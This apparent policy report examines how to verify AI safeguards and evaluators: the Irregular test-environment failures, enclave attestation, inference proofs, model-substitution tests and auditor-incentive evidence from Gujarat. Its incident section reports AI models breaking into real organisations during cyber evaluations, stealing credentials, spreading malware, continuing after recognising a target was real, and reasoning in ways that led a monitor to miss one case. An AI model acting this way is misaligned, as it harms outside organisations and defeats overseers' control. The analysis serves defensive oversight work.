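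Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own audit duties, a provision aimed partly at Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan released a new outline, but not the full text. The outline would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes as of December 1.

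The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, so Trahan could reintroduce her version without Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, the House Democrats' incoming caucus chair, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. President Trump could veto either bill, and his September document signalled that there would be no regulation for now.

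### When the evaluator supplied the faulty safeguard

Irregular, a security firm, tests new models for leading AI companies before release. It builds simulated computer networks and measures how well a model can break into them. The companies switch off the model's usual filters for these tests to see what it can do, so the main safeguard is containment, meaning that the model should have no way to reach real systems. In the tests that went wrong, Irregular was the intermediary that supplied this safeguard, and the AI companies were the principals relying on it.

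The failure was discovered because of another incident, which Irregular's faulty environments did not cause. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for signs that Claude had reached the internet during security tests.

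Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three cases, involving six runs, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. All three involved environments from Irregular. Anthropic's prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between the two firms.

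In the first case, Irregular's fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of the organisation behind that website, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the target as real but continued anyway. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, which ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's other systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

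Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had entered a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials for running the site. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data. Semafor reported that Meta's models had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI did not report that it had detected the incident with its own model earlier, so it probably learned of it because of a competitor's search.

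Irregular's own explanation in August, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, says that engineers normally check that a fictional company name doesn't match a real one, but missed this little-known domain. The firm typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs are full of simulated attacks that look much like real ones.

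Irregular's reasons explain why reading the logs didn't expose the problem. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. But before the tests began, somebody could have checked whether the environment was sealed by trying to open an outside website from inside it. Anthropic acknowledged that careful checks of every path to the internet would have helped, and that both firms could have done more. Both had apparently relied on a description of the safeguard without testing whether it was running.

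Higher penalties probably wouldn't have prevented this. Irregular gained nothing obvious from leaving the connection open and had a reputation to lose, so the earlier inequality doesn't explain its mistake. A simple test would have caught it, whatever the firm's incentives.

The two firms' accounts don't quite match. Irregular traces the public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each case. Irregular may be using "issue" loosely or referring mainly to the case that affected several customers, but outsiders can't settle this without the records.

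In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, containing a fourth case from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first diagnosis. In July it had blamed the incidents mainly on the test setup and accepted that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

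METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four cases, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Preparing for an outside investigator had already turned up a case that Anthropic's own search had missed. That discovery is good evidence for having independent auditors check the chain, even though an outside evaluator was originally at fault.

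Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support the FRONTIER Act, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is largely right about the Irregular cases, since the organisations Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything. Freedman runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, so he has a stake in that remedy. A licensed verifier with access to all of Anthropic's records might still have missed the open connection unless it had also tested the contractor's environment.

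Another evaluator had a better result with live monitoring that month. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a test that began on July 25, and models from OpenAI and another company went beyond what it had authorised. OpenAI reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour.

### A record for every test

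An evaluator that discovers a fault in its test environment has to work out which earlier tests the fault affected. Anthropic missed the fourth case because its search did not find every run with internet access. A column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that every evaluation leave a dated "receipt". It would record the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguard settings, and where the evidence is kept.

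The column would add two contract terms. The first would require an evaluator to tell a customer about any serious fault in an environment used for the customer's tests, even if the evaluator found the fault while working for someone else. The second would let the customer ask the evaluator to identify which of the customer's past tests the fault had affected. A large AI company can probably get this help by asking, and OpenAI got it without asking. A hospital that buys a single test of its summarising tool would need these terms in its contract.

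A receipt is only as reliable as the evaluator's method of filling it in. If Irregular's software had copied the network setting from the project plan, the receipt would have recorded "no internet access" and everyone would have kept believing it. The software should try to reach an outside address at the start of each run and store the result. The evaluator would still control that software, so a customer that distrusted the evaluator would want a back-check or a record signed by secure hardware. Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor, and plans to recheck its environments before each run, because anyone can register a fictional company's name as a real domain at any time.

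## The view that software should prove which safeguard ran

One weakness of contracts, logs and audit receipts is that the intermediary usually supplies the facts in them. Under the fourth view, software should replace those statements with evidence that anyone can check by calculation. If each summary reached the hospital with a proof that a particular filter had processed it, the hospital would not need to know whether the cloud host was honest, careful or under financial pressure, because a host that skipped the filter could not produce the proof.

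If the hospital's software rejects any summary without a valid proof, the hospital discovers a skipped filter on the first call. This brings p, the chance of discovery in the earlier inequality, close to 1 for that kind of neglect.

### How attestation works

The type of proof that takes the least computation uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a processor. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and shuts out the rest of the machine's software, including its operating system, so the firm running the machine cannot easily read or alter a program inside. The platform also holds a secret key for signing attestations.

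Attestation relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Changing one character of the data changes its hash, and nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe attestation for a public program f that takes a public input x and a secret input s and returns an output r.

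1. The enclave loads f, and the hardware records a hash of the program, called the measurement m.
2. The program runs and produces r = f(x, s).
3. The program computes d, a hash of x and r together.
4. The platform signs a document containing m and d.
5. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that m matches the hash of the published source code, and that d matches the question sent and the answer received.

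The operator cannot substitute a program that computes a false d, because a different program would have a different m. The secret input never appears in the document. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one more precaution, in which the user sends a random number, called a nonce, that must appear in the signed document. This stops an operator from passing off an old attestation as a new one.

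### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues applied this to AI agents that strangers run as online services. They use "guardrail" to mean a filter on an agent's inputs, outputs and actions. A developer may claim to use a respected open-source guardrail but skip it or quietly change it. Users cannot inspect the agent, and the developer has a legitimate reason to keep the agent's instructions private.

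The wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings. The enclave measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it as the secret input. The agent's traffic passes through the wrapper, so a user can verify the guardrail's exact code without seeing the agent. The system does not hide users' questions or the answers from the developer.

The team ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and tampered with the system. They changed a line of guardrail code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should have. This is good evidence that they implemented the scheme correctly, but a digital signature should always reveal a changed byte, and none of the trials attacked the enclave itself.

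The enclave added delays that a doctor waiting for a summary would barely notice. It made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. On one set of prompts, the average response time rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Each attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took the user 5 milliseconds.

The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. Over a year of continuous use, that is about $1,680 against $91. The machine cost more mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory, which requires a bigger machine. A firm selling software to hospitals would accept that price, though a hobbyist with a free chatbot might not.

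### What the user still has to trust

Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key. That is reasonable when the intermediary is a small developer renting a machine from Amazon. Their method is much less useful if the hospital wants to check a filter that Amazon runs, because Amazon would be signing a statement about its own conduct. Some other enclaves rely on keys from a chip maker such as Intel or AMD, which has less at stake in whether a cloud company's filter ran.

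The gap is bigger when models run on outside services. The experiments sent every model call to an external service. One of the two guardrails, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3, ran behind OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model hosts. The attestation therefore showed that the wrapper had asked OpenRouter for Llama Guard's verdict, but not which model gave it. *KNOX* (2026), a design for checking agents against regulations, closes this gap by having the verifier compare a hash of each model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) with the claimed model, including for the model that judges compliance.

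The wrapper also must have no flaws, since the developer's agent runs inside it unmeasured. An agent that could execute commands in the enclave might turn off the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text instructions, which cannot execute anything.

In their public demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the attestation covers the agent's answer but leaves the user's question out of the hash. In the example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it. A dishonest operator could take a genuine "yes, that is safe" from another conversation and attach it to this question. The full design includes the question in the hash, and a careful buyer should insist on that.

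Physical access to the machine is a harder problem. *πCreds* (2026) reports that attackers can extract attestation keys by inserting a device between a processor and its memory, which "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". Chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, notes that attestation identifies the software but not who controls the hardware. A hospital therefore has more reason to trust an integrator's attestation if the integrator rents its machines from a large cloud company than if it keeps them in its own office. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. This threat is plausible for a government buying foreign chips, though far-fetched for a hospital.

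Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. Because the guardrail is open source, a malicious developer can study it to find ways around it. Even without such an attack, Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe examples in their tests.

### Attested audits

Attestation can also address the problem that the model a customer uses may not be the one an ordinary audit tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the auditor loads encrypted tests into an enclave and the provider loads an encrypted model. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed score in a public log. Later, the customer talks to a model inside another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the log and signs each answer together with the score. The provider never sees the test questions, so it cannot train for them, and the auditor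 never sees the weights.

Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small Meta model, on ordinary processors because Amazon's enclaves could not use graphics chips (GPUs). It produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one and $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the 48-fold difference in cost between the enclave and the GPU therefore came from giving up the GPU. Compression also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%.

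Newer hardware has weakened the objection that secure modes are too slow. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that the company's Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of normal speed in their secure mode, which can span eight GPUs. This is the vendor's own best figure, but most customers could tolerate a much larger slowdown.

NVIDIA's post also explains that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. This gives evidence of what the machine loaded, but not of what happened to a particular prompt. Microsoft's filter, for example, lets requests through when it cannot finish in time. If it ran in an enclave, the start-up attestation would remain valid even for unfiltered answers, because letting requests through is part of the program. KNOX addresses this with little overhead. The enclave creates its own signing key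 at start-up, the hardware attests to that key once, and the enclave then uses the key to sign a record of each task and the checks attached to it.

### Proving or repeating the computation

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusted hardware. It lets a checker verify that a computation produced a given result without seeing the secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each answer.

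Until recently, proving which software ran took too much computation to be practical for large models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió una respuesta* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens a second on the same model, or 1,000 in roughly nine seconds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check, and that the GPU time is 72 to 94 times what it takes to run the model normally.

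The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which a single patient's notes could easily exceed. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks words without randomness, so the provider would have to serve that version. Solberg (2026), who describes a competing system in *Sable*, points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and that a reply cut short still passes as a complete, shorter one.

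Sable proves whole replies, including the random choices, at 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model. A 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters costs 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The most likely next token also differs between Sable's whole-number version of the model and the original about 14% of the time.

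For safeguards, it may be better to prove only the filter. Filters are often much smaller than the models they guard, and an open-source filter's weights don't need to be kept secret. If Sable's cost fell in proportion to model size, a filter with 8 billion parameters would cost about 1.6 cents per 4,096 tokens. The hospital would still have to trust the host about which model wrote the summary, but it would have a mathematical proof of the filter's verdict on that summary.

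A customer who can get the weights can instead repeat some of the work, which takes less computation. Two runs of a model usually differ slightly because of rounding, so a mismatch by itself is weak evidence of cheating. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) have both sides use the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. An honest provider's tokens should then almost always match the checker's, and the provider does no extra work.

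The customer needs to recheck only a sample of requests. If an intermediary cheats on a share ρ of requests and the customer rechecks n chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one cheat is 1 − (1 − ρ)^n, assuming that a recheck always exposes a cheat. Thirty rechecks give about a 96% chance of catching an intermediary that cheats on 10% of requests. If it cheats on 1%, the customer needs about 300 rechecks for a similar chance. The intermediary must not know in advance which requests the customer will recheck.

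*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies the same idea within a single answer. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, and the customer asks to see one random path through it. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system, zkLLM. The faster method requires the customer to assume that a different calculation would produce recognisably different values.

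### Testing whether the named model is behind the interface

The methods described so far need the provider's cooperation. Without it, a customer can only send requests and study the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats checking which model is being served as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the interface serves the model it names, so its answers follow the same probability distribution as the genuine model's. The tester collects answers from both and rejects the hypothesis if they differ by more than chance would explain. A common measure of the difference, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity between the two sets of answers with the similarity within each set.

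Some resellers appear to cheat. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, each a model offered by one of three such services, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official interface and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running, but not proof. Their results don't extend to the large cloud marketplaces, which they excluded.

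These tests are difficult because honest providers choose their own randomness settings, repetition penalties and standing instructions, all of which change the text. A tester who compares an honest provider with a single reference setup may accuse it of fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore tests the composite null hypothesis that the interface serves the named model in one of many legitimate configurations.

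The method scores how surprising each answer is to the named model. It then finds the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, that makes the whole batch look most typical. Finally, it counts the answers that are still surprising by more than three standard deviations. A different temperature shifts the whole batch, while substituting a cheaper model for some requests leaves individual answers that are unusually surprising.

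Using 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in total, the method wrongly flagged each honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute answered a tenth of the requests, the method raised the alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, recalibrated for the same range of honest configurations, never did so in the settings tried.

Even with a good test, one alarm leaves plenty of doubt. Suppose that one supplier in 20 cheats, and that the test catches 69% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest suppliers. The probability that a flagged supplier is cheating is then 0.0345 / (0.0345 + 0.0475), or about 42%. A second alarm adds less evidence than it seems to, because an unusual but honest setup that triggered the test once will probably trigger it again.

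Several things can defeat such tests:

- A close relative of the named model may write text that is too similar. In one of API-TAIL's 16 settings, an earlier release of the same model answered a tenth of the requests and the method never noticed, even with 400 requests.
- A provider may recognise the test and send it to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed their queries to avoid recognisable patterns for this reason.
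- A provider can train a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint, as *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes.
- An honest change may look like fraud. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to avoid this by comparing which tools an agent chooses to use, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a new system prompt can change those choices too.

API-TAIL also needs the named model's weights, so it cannot test a closed model such as Claude. *KBF* (2026) does not need the weights. It asks questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model's answers are stable, and compares the replies with those from the official interface. It caught all 155 substitutions and rejected none of 16 honest controls. These results are encouraging, but 16 controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

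All of these tests identify models. A filter usually returns a one-word verdict, or none that the customer can see, so there is little text to analyse. A hospital would learn more about whether its filter is running by sending the fifty prohibited test requests described earlier.

### Adoption, and why an intermediary might refuse

The components for such proof are already on sale. πCreds notes that many companies now run language models in hardware-isolated environments. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that fifteen already had commercial technology behind them. But Ansari concluded that they are ready only where the deployer cooperates and users have limited skill and resources. The threats the paper considers include a deployer that subverts attestation or lies about which model it runs. As for zero-knowledge proofs, UA.News'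 *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports no current plans to introduce FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

An intermediary may have good reasons to refuse to prove which safeguard it ran. The measurement m is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to, so the intermediary must publish its filter, which also helps people evade it. An auditor could instead inspect the filter in confidence and vouch for its hash, but customers would then have to trust the auditor. Every update also changes m, so a host that patches its filter weekly must get a new hash approved each week, or customers will reject good answers.

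Firms also have less respectable reasons to refuse. A firm that signs a record of every call can no longer claim to be unaware of lapses, and a missing signature could become evidence against it in court. Jin and colleagues expect honest developers to adopt proofs anyway, because proofs would set them apart in a market where users have little reason to trust anyone. If that happens, a refusal will start to look suspicious, but while few firms offer proofs, the hospital can infer almost nothing from one.

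A model provider trying to restrain its customers faces a different obstacle, because attestations normally go to whoever receives the answer, and Anthropic received nothing from the Pentagon's classified systems. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a mechanism that could help. The provider encrypts its model before handing it over, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only to an enclave that has proved it is running the approved software. If that software had included an agreed filter, Palantir could not have run Claude without it, and Anthropic would not have needed to see any prompts.

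The Pentagon would probably have refused. If Anthropic ran the key service, it could withhold the key the next time a machine restarted, which is close to the "kill switch" Anthropic told the court it did not have. If the Pentagon ran the service instead, it could approve a version of the software without the filter. The two sides would have needed a third party that both trusted to hold the key.

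## Do auditors report truthfully when the audited firm pays them?

The third view depends on auditors reporting truthfully. So does the fourth when an intermediary keeps its filter's code secret and asks an auditor to vouch for the filter. In most industries, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor.

The best evidence on how this payment arrangement affects auditors' reports comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

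### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

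The plants hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

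- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

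Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Audit readings for airborne particles just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
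| Back-check readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the reported readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The back-checks didn't find this cluster, which they would have shown if plants had tuned their equipment to pass narrowly or the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were. The new system reduced false reporting, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

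About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the 0.21 fall. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall was only 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think the extreme readings were real.

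### What the design cannot separate

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment of auditors, central payment, back-checks or the bonus caused most of the effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the extra money without auditing more carefully. If there are back-checks but the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency continues to help the auditor win business.

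The evidence on the bonus is weaker. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. But the bonus can't be the whole explanation, because reports from the treated plants were already higher in the first year. Collecting and analysing the samples cost an auditor about 20,000 rupees, and the gap between the highest and lowest fees was only 17,500, so an auditor who cared only about that year's money would have done slightly better by inventing the readings. Most auditors probably also cared about being hired again or keeping their certificates.

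The design is much better at ruling out that the new system simply attracted more honest people. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund was paying.

The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers note that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking of audits in January 2015. 3ie doesn't list central payment or the bonus among the changes.

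### How payment corrupts reports without a bribe

A plant can get a false reading without bribing anyone, because it chooses its next auditor. An auditor who reports a violation may lose that client, and other plants may hear about it. An auditor known to be lenient gets more work. When the result is known in advance, the auditor can also skip the laboratory tests and charge less.

The market can drift towards leniency even if no auditor ever changes a judgement to please a client. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 plants all break the rules slightly. Half have a strict auditor, who reports the violation, and half have a lenient one, who sincerely gives them the benefit of the doubt. Each year, half of the plants with a strict auditor leave and pick a new one at random from a pool that is half strict and half lenient. The other plants keep their auditors. The number of plants with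 a strict auditor falls by a quarter each year, from 50 to about 12 after five years.

This kind of drift may be a bigger risk in AI audits than in measuring dust, because AI audits depend more on judgement. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a company's evidence for its monitoring is adequate.

Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings that investors rely on. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because the agencies may differ in other ways, but it comes from a rich, closely watched market where reputation should matter more than it did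 in Gujarat.

In a 2003 study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Paying an AI evaluator generously might therefore do little to make its reports more truthful unless someone back-checks them.

### From pollution to AI safeguards

Back-checks in Gujarat were simple in principle because the engineers could use the same kind of instrument at the same outlet as the auditor and compare the reading with a legal limit. Most AI safeguards have no legal limit, and test results depend on which prompts the tester chooses. Suppose an auditor reports that a filter missed 2% of 200 prohibited requests, and a back-checker finds that it missed 5% of another 200. The gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 requests each, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, but the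 two might still have chosen requests of different difficulty, or the host might have updated the filter between the tests.

A missing limit also removes the clearest sign of dishonest reporting. Without a rule that a filter may miss at most 5%, for example, there is no reason for dishonestly reported miss rates to cluster at 4.9%.

Some claims about safeguards are as easy to check as a chimney's emissions. A second auditor can find out whether a host kept its logs for 30 days, whether the deployed model is the one the first auditor tested, or whether a test environment such as Irregular's is connected to the internet.

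For the harder claims, the back-checker could plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. In an AI audit, the host could switch off part of the filter on a test copy and tell only the back-checker. If the auditor then reports that the filter is complete, it either didn't check or didn't report what it found. This test requires no legal limit or agreement on the right miss rate, but it does require the host's cooperation, and a host that also wanted a good report could tip off the auditor.

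Back-checks would also have to be more frequent in AI. If each plant has a 20% chance of a back-check, a Gujarat team that invents its readings at all 15 plants has about a 3.5% chance of avoiding every check. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that invents its results for all four of its clients in a year would have a 41% chance.

### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies, as METR does, still faces the incentive problem seen in Gujarat. If it publishes an unwelcome report, it can lose access to the next model, much as a strict auditor lost the next plant as a client. Losing one AI developer also matters more than losing one plant, because there are far fewer developers than plants.

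Evaluators can also have personal and professional ties to the companies they assess. METR has disclosed, NPR reports, that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Andrew Freedman, the FRONTIER Act supporter, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which "probably" means that their careers have crossed with those of the people they assess. Excluding everyone with a connection might leave few people able to do the work.

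The short deadlines that AI evaluators face resemble the low fees paid to auditors in Gujarat. But SecureBio disclosed how its deadline had limited its assessment, while many of the Gujarat auditors filed complete reports with invented numbers. Nobody has yet shown that AI evaluators falsify results, and the evidence so far only shows conditions under which auditors elsewhere did.

Confidentiality makes it harder to find out whether auditors report truthfully. Auditors can build a reputation for accuracy only if somebody can compare their reports with the truth. AI companies' published summaries of outside evaluations often give few details of how the evaluator reached the result. But some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, which lets rivals check them.

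### Proposed independence rules

AI evaluators have mostly proposed disclosure. Several organisations follow AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio used. Its questions cover conflicts of interest and working conditions. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it balances "required skills and potential bias".

Disclosing conflicts of interest is worthwhile, but it did little in Gujarat, where everyone already knew about the conflict and the regulator responded by reviewing the reports mostly as a formality. An outsider who reads that an evaluator depends on a company for access has reason to trust the report less, but still doesn't know what an evaluator without that tie would have written.

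Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits, but only from their third level of assurance. Under the cheaper audits they recommend for now, the company would still choose and pay its auditor. This is probably realistic, since nobody has set up a fund to pay for audits.

Financial auditing has gone further in limiting auditors' conflicts of interest, though not as far as the Gujarat experiment. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted what else those auditors could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the securities regulator also argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. A rule against side business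 would raise questions about Accenture's role as both Anthropic's evaluator and its sales partner, but it would not address METR's need for access.

Assigning evaluators at random, with a legal right to access, would stop developers from shopping around and remove the evaluators' reason to be agreeable. A regulator or an industry body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one for each new model, and the developer would have to give that evaluator the same access as any other. Because a biology lab can't assess cyberattacks, the draw could take place within each specialism, but some specialisms may have only two or three qualified groups.

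### The Delve allegations

In 2026 there was a dispute over the audit reports that software companies, including AI companies, show their customers. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps firms obtain security reports such as SOC 2, in which accountants assess a company's controls over security, availability and privacy. A hospital might well ask its integrator for a SOC 2 report.

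On March 18, an anonymous author alleged that Delve produced fraudulent reports. The author was a former client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, in the business magazine Inc., summarises the claims, which include near-identical reports for hundreds of clients, invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and auditors abroad who approved reports without proper checks.

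Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports, that customers may use their own auditor or one from Delve's network, and that similar wording is normal because companies follow the same standards. Delve's founders later called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Sherry notes that some people have speculated that the posts' author has ties to a competitor.

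Outlets have confirmed less than the posts allege. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Several customers left or said they would. One of them, the dictation company Wispr Flow, reviewed its own security and found gaps "between policy and implementation". The gaps are worrying because the company had relied on Delve, but they don't show that anyone fabricated a report. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, treats the matter as unresolved and suggests that such practices are not the norm.

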